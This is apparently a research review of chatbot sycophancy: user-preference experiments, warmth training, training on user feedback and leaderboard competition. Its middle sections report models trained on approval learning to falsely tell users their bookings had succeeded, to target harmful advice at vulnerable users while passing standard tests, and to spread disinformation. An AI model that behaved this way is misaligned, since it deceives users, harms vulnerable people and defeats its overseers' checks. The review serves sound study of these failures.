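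People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say their choice was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging version more often said theirs gave the most objective advice. In a separate test with 391 people, the sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and making people feel valued, but not for practical information.

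This differs from what people say they want from a chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people in advance, the participants said they valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. A company that asked its customers what they wanted could therefore build a different product from one that watched which chatbot they chose.

The 45 percent who chose another version are also potential customers, and a company could offer them a more candid setting. But if it trains one model on everyone's combined choices, the model will shift toward what the majority prefers, and users who wanted to be challenged will also get a more agreeable chatbot.

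The appeal of affirmation also lasted beyond one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start than those with the neutral version, and the feeling grew faster. They also rated the conversations as more helpful. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), so what they liked was not clearly good for them. Participants earned a bonus for completing the sessions, so the study did not test whether users return of their own accord. Dropout rates were similar across the versions.

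### More flattery than usual

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is the best evidence against the idea that companies might gain by making their chatbots ever more flattering because people like being flattered. In that experiment, about 1,500 people in the United States each worked through ten of 30 decision problems, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing an investment or estimating a tax bill. For many of these, a better decision earned more money. Before about two-thirds of their decisions, participants had a short conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot had ordinary instructions, sometimes with an extra one to help the participant feel confident in whatever they were leaning toward.

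The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning, which made it about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models. The extra instruction increased that share to 77 percent.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. They knew that the experimenters would honour this choice for a random 1 percent of participants, so it had a small but real consequence. Participants wanted the same chatbot 65 percent of the time. The extra flattery lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points and reduced enjoyment by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. It also made participants find the chatbot slightly less useful.

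The fall of 1.5 points in demand is not significant at the 5 percent level, so it is weak evidence that people dislike additional flattery. It is much better evidence that they don't want it, because the margin of error leaves almost no room for an increase. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raised demand by 5.6 points, so in this setting a company would have done far better to improve its model than to make it more flattering.

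The same people could produce all three of these results if they like a chatbot more as it becomes more agreeable, but only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues compared an ordinary level of approval with constant disapproval, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirmation with neutrality and challenge. In both cases, people could easily prefer the more agreeable chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared an ordinary level of agreeableness with a higher one, and the increase may not make people like the chatbot any more.

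If models are already as sycophantic as users like best, making them more sycophantic would not raise ratings, and a large reduction would lower them. A small reduction would have little effect, since satisfaction changes slowly near its peak. However, the decision experiment did not test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, so the ordinary chatbot could be at the peak or past it. If it is past the peak, a company would please its users by making it less sycophantic.

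The subject of the conversation probably matters as well. Participants can lose a bonus if a chatbot approves a bad estimate of a tax bill, but they lose nothing during the conversation if it approves of how they treated a friend. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* were more keen to consult a chatbot about complex problems and problems with a correct answer, and less keen to do so about moral ones.

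The vote data support this explanation. For contested claims, where there is real evidence or expert disagreement on both sides, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger lean toward agreement on moral or interpersonal subjects than on factual ones. The gaps were 19.6 versus 7.8 points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 versus 9.8 in HH-RLHF, and 3.3 versus 1.1 in Community Alignment. The pattern is the same in all three datasets, although many of their other results differ.

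Experience with different chatbots is the least convincing explanation for the disagreement, at least over these short periods. Repeated use might teach people to see through flattery, and participants in the decision experiment talked to a chatbot six or seven times in about an hour and could compare its different styles, while those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments saw only one style. But the people who sampled three chatbots could also compare them, and most still chose the sycophantic one. Three weeks of conversations did not put people off sycophancy either.

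The effects of the amount of flattery and the subject of conversation are harder to separate, because the studies changed both at once. An experiment could separate them by raising sycophancy in several steps, both in personal conversations and in paid decisions. Until then, the safest conclusion is that people reward approval when they talk about themselves, and that nobody has shown they want more of it than chatbots already give.

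### Agreement or tact?

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be good manners. Isley and colleagues argue that common measures fail to distinguish sycophancy from conversational receptiveness, which means showing that you have understood and considered another person's view, whether or not you share it. For example, a receptive critic asked about someone's favourite poem might say that its appeal is easy to see but that it has serious flaws.

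To test this, they took Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them to be more receptive. They then scored both versions on four common indicators of social sycophancy: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing and positivity. The rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic, even though 97.9 percent of them kept the original verdict.

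Two hundred participants preferred receptive rewrites of human comments, rating them 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and said they would rather take their own problems to someone who wrote that way. Participants who thought the person in the story was in the wrong liked the rewrites at least as much, so they were not simply taking that person's side. Rewriting replies from language models raised ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already receptive. Part of the large effect for human comments may therefore be due to the bluntness of Reddit comments. The rewrites may also have been more fluent.

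This criticism does little to weaken Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which varied the chatbot's verdict and not just its tone. Participants cared about whether the chatbot took their side, but in one experiment, making the reply sound warm and human rather than neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on its rated quality or on people's willingness to return.

The vote data are more open to another explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale rates a soft challenge as more agreeable than a strong one, so some of the 23.4-point gap for invalid moral claims could come from people who wanted a gentler correction. They also used a stricter measure, which counts only responses that agreed when they should have objected. Across all topics, preferred responses in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF were only slightly more likely to do this. The wish for gentler correction therefore seems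 to explain at least part of the apparent preference for agreement.

People do not like every kind of flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups. Readers tended to view the chatbot favourably when it seemed excited about the conversation, and unfavourably when it seemed obsequious, for example by flattering the user excessively or being too eager to please. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed. These readers were judging how a chatbot treated somebody else, and flattery is presumably easier to spot when it is aimed at another person. Still, the results suggest that user ratings could make a chatbot more enthusiastic but less obsequious.

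Even if users only want tact, a company that tries to provide it may also make its model agree with them more. Isley and colleagues measured this by describing the same conflict from the user's point of view and from a neutral one, and checking whether the model's verdict changed. A score of 0.5 means the change of viewpoint made no difference on average, and a higher score means the model favoured the user. Telling the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When each model instead settled on a verdict first and then rephrased it, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies were still much more receptive than before. A chatbot can therefore be tactful without favouring the user, but in these tests that required rephrasing the verdict in a separate step.

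## What happens when models are trained for approval or sales

A company that wants a warm chatbot is more likely to train it to sound warm than to add a separate step that rephrases each answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether such training changes only the tone.

### Training for warmth

The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to sound warmer. The new replies contained more empathy, informal language and validation, but the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then trained five models to imitate these replies. One was GPT-4o itself, and the other four had downloadable weights and between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

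The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent for the original versions and were 7.4 percentage points higher on average for the warm ones. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9 points).

The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. The warm models' error rate was about seven points higher even without such a hint, so roughly four of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to defer to the user. The gap was also unusually large, at 11.9 points, when users said they were sad. This is a problem for companies that sell companionship, whose customers presumably often write when they feel low. The article's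 summary gives the overall increase as 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages. That range presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The cold versions consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the conditions. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

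This control is good evidence that retraining itself did not cause the damage. It gives less evidence about which part of warmth was responsible. The warm replies contained validating language, so the models were trained to validate users as well as to be friendly. That could explain why they deferred to false beliefs, but it less easily explains their extra mistakes on plain trivia questions. The control is also weaker for GPT-4o, because its cold version needed a lower learning rate, so each training step changed the model less.

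A company could easily miss the loss of accuracy, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, apart from the smallest model, and refused harmful requests about as often. Customers who choose a chatbot for its warmth may therefore also get a less accurate one, although neither they nor the company intended it.

This outcome may be avoidable. The models in this experiment learned only from warm examples, but a company can also reward accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest doing that, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they tested neither. They found that a system prompt asking for warmth caused similar errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

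### Training on users' approval

In the warmth experiment, the researchers decided what the models should imitate. In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues instead rewarded models for approval, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They published the paper in November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, for which OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

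The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to other language models playing the part of users, who rated its replies. Training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the process started again with the changed model. There were four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit and rewarded the model for giving it.
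- In the booking setting, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did try it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement with their opinions.

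Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The booking assistant falsely told users that their booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

Williams and colleagues set up the simulated users to reward such behaviour, so these results do not show that real people would reward it. They also admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. But the experiment does show how readily a model can learn through training to exploit a flaw in people's ratings, even when it starts out well behaved.

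In a variant of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, and the other 98 percent rewarded good advice. The prompts contained background information about each user, which made the 2 percent seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged the harmful habits of the 2 percent and gave everyone else appropriate advice, even when the background information did not directly describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

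The formula for drift toward agreement applies to each prompt separately, which explains why the majority did not protect the minority. If a prompt reveals what kind of person is writing, the two groups' ratings concern different prompts, so ratings from the 98 percent do not offset those from the 2 percent. A company that trains on pooled ratings could therefore get a model that treats most customers well and a few very badly.

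Ordinary tests would probably miss a model that misbehaves with only 2 percent of users. Its misbehaviour raises the average rate by at most two percentage points, and not at all if the test includes no such users. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

As one of two kinds of remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have believed the remedy had worked.

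The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, and although filtering often helped, no version worked reliably in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning in the therapy setting, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading that reasoning would not have been a reliable check either.

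### The same loop with real people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since tested preference training with real people. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had talked to various chatbots and rated the replies. Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everybody's ratings together, and the other also adapted to each individual. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned and talked to both trained versions, the original model and a version whose prompt described the person using it, without knowing which was which.

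People preferred the two trained versions, which were also more sycophantic, more verbose and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Adapting to the individual brought little extra benefit, so most of the gain came from tastes that people shared. Meta had already trained the original model on preferences, and a further round still made it more sycophantic.

This experiment is the closest of these to the commercial process, because real people supplied the ratings and then judged the trained versions. It does not show that people preferred those versions because they were sycophantic, since training changed several traits at once and people often like longer replies. It also covers only one round of training and conversations of a few minutes.

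The result seems to conflict with the small effect that Yang and colleagues found in three open models. One possible explanation is that Kirk's participants rated replies to their own messages, where Shapira and colleagues expected the bias toward agreement to be strongest. Many of the conversations were also about values or controversial subjects, and people's votes favour agreement more on moral subjects than on factual ones.

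Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in the same order as the real participants, but they predicted individual judgements poorly, raised different subjects and varied much less. Simulated users may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a large audience prefers overall, but a poor guide to how a particular minority would respond. This is a greater problem for Williams and colleagues' targeting result than for experiments that train on the majority's choice.

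### Training to win customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the majority's choice. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices good behaviour. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks, in which the models wrote a sales pitch for an Amazon product, a campaign speech for a political candidate and a social media post about a news story. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

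For each item, the model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. One training method trained the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning it had written before that message. The other, text feedback, did the same and also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems.

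The table shows the results for text feedback, with win rates measured against the original model.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Problem | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
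| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populism | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
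| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the absolute changes were small. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose 39.6 percent, from nine misleading pitches out of 1,024 to about 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Its disinformation rate rose more substantially, by 188.6 percent, from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57, although readers liked the trained model better.

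The study's best-known figures can also be misleading, because its summary pairs gains and harms that did not always occur together. It reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain increased deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from one model trained with one method.

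The labels cover more than their names suggest. "Disinformation" means any number or quantitative claim that is missing from the source, whether or not it is harmful or false. In one example, a post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article had said at least 78. "Populism" covers charged phrases such as promises to fight for the people. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgement on 20 examples per problem, which is too few to show how reliable the labels are for problems that occur in one or two messages in a hundred.

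The false claims that GPT-4o detected explain little of the trained models' success. It flagged only 2.6 percent of the trained Llama's sales pitches as misleading. If those pitches had won every comparison instead of half, they would have added 1.3 points to Llama's win rate, which rose by 5.9. By the same calculation, disinformation could account for at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained on social media. Most of both gains must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, and the false claims were probably more a by-product than a cause. If so, a company could remove them and keep most of its sales. Populist phrases, by contrast, appeared in a quarter or more of the speeches, so they could well have helped to win votes.

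El and Zou did not report a comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have played the same role as the cold models in the warmth experiment. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the change in behaviour came from the audience's preferences and how much from extra training on the model's own writing.

Another limitation is the simulated audience, which included film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, and on average populism and misrepresentation still rose by almost a fifth. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly, so the increases in populism and misrepresentation are the more dependable findings.

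A check with real people supports the gain in sales. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the share in the simulation. However, nobody spent any money, and the check covered only one model and one task. It also did not examine whether recognising a false claim would have put people off. Unlike the simulated customers, real ones can look up a product or return it.

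OpenAI restricts some training of this kind. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through the company's service for customising models, the service rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Agreement without human ratings

A company can remove human raters from training and still reward agreement. Many developers have a language model judge replies against written criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of including an attractive quality, such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony, in the rubric.

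They had a language model write two rubrics for each of 20 such values, one that emphasised the value and one that favoured its opposite. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric and measured how often it agreed when it should have objected. The rate averaged 39.88 percent with the rubrics that emphasised a value and 36.93 percent with those that favoured its opposite, a difference of 2.95 points. A neutral rubric gave 37.89 percent, so emphasising a value raised the rate by only about two points.

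The researchers chose 20 values from a list of about 3,600 because these seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For all 20, the rubric that emphasised the value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Values such as intellectual objectivity reduced it, so a company can also use a rubric to make its model more candid.

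Some of the rubrics were close to explicit instructions to reward sycophancy. Under the one for social harmony, the judge was supposed to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". An average difference of 3 points seems small given such instructions, but it was still growing when training stopped. It rose from 1.07 points after 250 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so longer training might have produced a much larger effect.

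Adding a profile of the user to the prompt can have a larger effect, without any training. Many chatbots store information about their users and use it this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user, followed by a message designed to get the model to agree with that user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 6.97 points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

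A profile of somebody else had no clear effect on agreement, and a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly reduced it. When such a conversation came between the correct profile and the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points.

The 6.97-point figure probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, because the fictional users had unusually clear views and the messages were written to fit them. Still, the result shows that a feature customers may want for convenience can make a chatbot more agreeable. The effect is also easier to undo than a change made in training, since a company can leave the profile out when a question needs a factual answer.

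Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34 percent of cases when the message suggested that the user did not want disagreement, compared with 14 percent when the user seemed open to it. These commercial models were therefore already adjusting to what each user seemed to want, though much more mildly than the model Williams and colleagues trained.

### From experiments to products

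These experiments leave little doubt that training for approval can make a model more sycophantic and that training for a warm tone can make it less accurate. They do not show how large these effects are in the chatbots people use, and there are reasons to expect that the effects could be smaller or larger than in the experiments.

Most of the experiments trained small models toward a single goal. The effects could be smaller in commercial models, because companies combine approval with rewards for accuracy and safety, and their staff can stop a release that looks wrong. But companies also train for longer, repeat the process with each release, and have far more ratings from real users, including users who are unusually easy to please or mislead, which could make the effects larger.

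A chatbot's overall level of sycophancy doesn't show how much training for approval contributed, because much of the sycophancy can come from other stages of training. Before any preference training, the three models that Yang and colleagues studied scored 41 to 53 percent on a test of social sycophancy after learning only from text, and about 75 to 84 percent after learning to imitate example answers. In one of the models, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions later rose from 82 to 94 percent during a stage of training that rewards verifiably correct answers rather than pleasing ones.

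To measure the effect of training for approval, a company would therefore have to train two versions of the same product that differ only in the weight given to user feedback, then test how often each agrees with false claims. Meta's experiment with hearts had almost this design, but its main measures were hearts and helpfulness.

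## Leaderboards and tests on live users

Companies rarely publish experiments that isolate the effect of user feedback. They do publish their ranks on public leaderboards and, occasionally, results from tests on their own users. This evidence comes from very large numbers of people choosing between real products. Its main weakness is that the products differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference people responded to.

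### How votes become a rating

The best-known leaderboard is LMArena, which now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models chosen by the site. The visitor may continue the conversation before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model cannot win on its reputation.

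A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, the same rule that turns people's choices into reward scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out the calculation. Each model has one number for its strength, and a logistic regression finds the numbers that best fit the recorded votes. The site puts them on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of d points means:

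win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91 percent. A gap of one between two reward scores would be about 174 points on this scale.

The leaders are usually much closer than that. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company's announcement of a new version of its chatbot, calls a 31-point lead over the nearest rival "commanding". That lead corresponds to a win rate of 54 percent. When the best models are this close, a trait that changes a few percent of votes can decide which one ranks first.

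First place is valuable because investors and journalists use the ranking to compare companies. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that these scores had become a basis for judging billions of dollars of investment. Companies compete closely for first place. In November 2024, a Google model took it on the 14th, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced that model on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st.

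*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how leaderboard competition can affect the product. Developers typically finish with several candidate versions that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks, and a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one they release. The votes of people trying out anonymous models on a website can therefore influence a chatbot that millions of others use.

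### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known example of a model tuned for the leaderboard is an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta entered it on LMArena when releasing the Llama 4 models in April 2025, but the version people could download was different. LMArena then added the downloadable version as well.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results so that people could see what voters had liked, and promised to change its policies.

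The case is weak evidence about deployed models because Meta entered one version on the leaderboard and released a different one for download. A company can win votes with a version made for the leaderboard without changing the model its customers use.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Meta had tried many versions before it settled on one. Singh and colleagues examined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found 27 anonymous Meta models on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. Another 16 were on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten private models on the main site between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. The practice was common by that April, when LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests and just over 400 public models.

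Developers could see the scores of all their private versions and did not have to publish the lower ones. Singh and colleagues' main objection is that every score contains some luck, and the best of many is likely to be one of the luckier ones. A company that tests more versions will therefore get a higher published score even if its models are no better.

To check this, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

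LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. With a margin of about 20 points either way, two identical copies will differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 points is unsurprising. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores gains from this noise.

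The larger dispute is over how much testing several versions of a model raises its score. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently. In one place they wrote that testing ten versions adds 100 points, and in another that testing twenty adds 50. LMArena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in.

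The gain depends mostly on how many votes each version receives. If a company submitted 27 identical copies, each with a margin of error of 20 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. More votes per copy would shrink both the margin and the gain.

Luck of this kind affects a company's rank but not how its models behave. Real differences between the versions matter more for commercial selection. Suppose the true strengths of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The version with the best score would then be about 36 points better than the average version, and luck would add about 9 more points to its score. New votes would remove only the 9 points, and the chosen version would still win about 55 percent of comparisons with an average one.

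LMArena regards this as a benefit. It argues that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that a good test should help companies find their best one. The argument is sound if "better" means more popular with voters. But the winner could also be the most flattering of the 27, and neither side tested for that.

Companies can also learn from the conversations. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on LMArena. They trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising LMArena's share from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tests. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result does not measure human votes. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but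 the experiment still suggests that a developer can adapt a model to the kinds of prompts that the site's visitors write.

The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three.

### How much style is worth

Voters can reward an answer's appearance as well as its content. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced rankings meant to separate the two. The method adds four features to the regression: the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. It divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) counts as 2 percent when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but as a third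 when they have 20 and 40. The regression estimates how many votes these features explain and adjusts each model's score accordingly.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. Li and colleagues note that the method can over-correct, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more.

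In April 2025 the site extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. A language model sorted replies into five groups, from very negative to very positive (extremely enthusiastic, encouraging or cheerful). According to Arena, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. A 64 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 points, about three times the lead that xAI called commanding.

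When the site adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose. This supports the idea that Maverick ranked high partly because of its style, but does not prove it, because cheerful models may also give better answers. Only an experiment that changed the tone alone could separate the two effects.

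Neutral replies lost the vote to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to make fun of them and enjoy it when the chatbot does. People seem to like a chatbot that reacts to them, which could encourage a company to give its model a stronger persona without making it more agreeable.

None of these adjustments measures agreement. The votes analysed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much it raises a model's score. The two replies differed in agreeableness in 48.2 percent of pairs, and the more agreeable one won 58.9 percent of those. A model that was the more agreeable one in all of those pairs, and won them at that rate, would win 54.3 percent of all comparisons if it won half of the rest. This is a gain of about 30 points, which is enough to matter near the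 top of the leaderboard.

The estimate is generous, because no model is always the more agreeable one and much of the preference came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite earlier work on four datasets in which the replies people preferred were only slightly more often socially sycophantic. Tone therefore seems to influence votes more than agreement does. A company that optimises for votes would probably get a more enthusiastic chatbot first, and a more agreeable one mainly where the two traits go together.

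Style control had evidently become the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, since the site announced that month that its search leaderboard would go back to the unadjusted method. With style control, a company that wants a high published rank gains less from long, heavily formatted answers. But if it trains on the votes themselves, its model will still learn whatever style the voters liked.

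### The rules in 2026

LMArena changed some of its rules after the two disputes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has labelled a score "preliminary" if it comes from anonymous testing before a release. It removes the label once enough new votes arrive, which deals with the problem of luck.

The 30 April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard, except those about to be released. For these, the developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena takes it off the leaderboard and tests it again. An entry like the experimental Maverick would therefore no longer qualify unless Meta released that version.

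Companies may still test as many versions as the site has room for and keep the losing scores private. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a newer version of the rules, keeps this policy and says the site shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. The April version also let developers choose a system prompt for a public model's test, but the newer one doesn't mention this.

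These changes make the leaderboard fairer, but they may also strengthen selection on the models people use. When Meta could enter one version and release another, its customers did not necessarily get the traits voters liked. A company that must release the version it entered also passes those traits on to its customers, whether they are clearer explanations or more flattery.

The site has started to rank models on what they do as well as what voters like. Since June 2026, its leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code, has used signals such as file downloads, retries and users' corrections. In October the site added an "Alignment Index", which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task. These rankings could reward a company for making its model more honest about its work, though they do not measure flattery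 in ordinary conversation.

### Grok from version 4 to 4.6

A company with enough users can also run its own comparisons between versions. The clearest published series that includes both users' preferences and sycophancy comes from xAI, the company behind Grok. From 1 to 14 November 2025, it gave early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users without announcing them. During this period it ran blind comparisons on live traffic between the new model and the one then in use. Grok 4.1 won 64.78 percent of them. Turning the rating formula around gives the equivalent lead:

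d = 400 × log₁₀(0.6478 / 0.3522) ≈ 106 points

This is close to the 100-point gap between very positive and neutral replies on LMArena. xAI also reported that the version of the model that reasons before it answers ranked first on LMArena, with 1483 points, and that the version that answers immediately ranked second, with 1465. Grok 4 had ranked 33rd. The company did not publish the number of comparisons in its live test or explain how it counted ties.

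xAI had used reinforcement learning to improve Grok's style, personality and helpfulness, and the announcement illustrates the result with a user who misses their cat. The previous Grok offered sympathy and asked for a favourite memory. Grok 4.1 wrote about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep, told the user that they had given it a good life, and ended with a heart.

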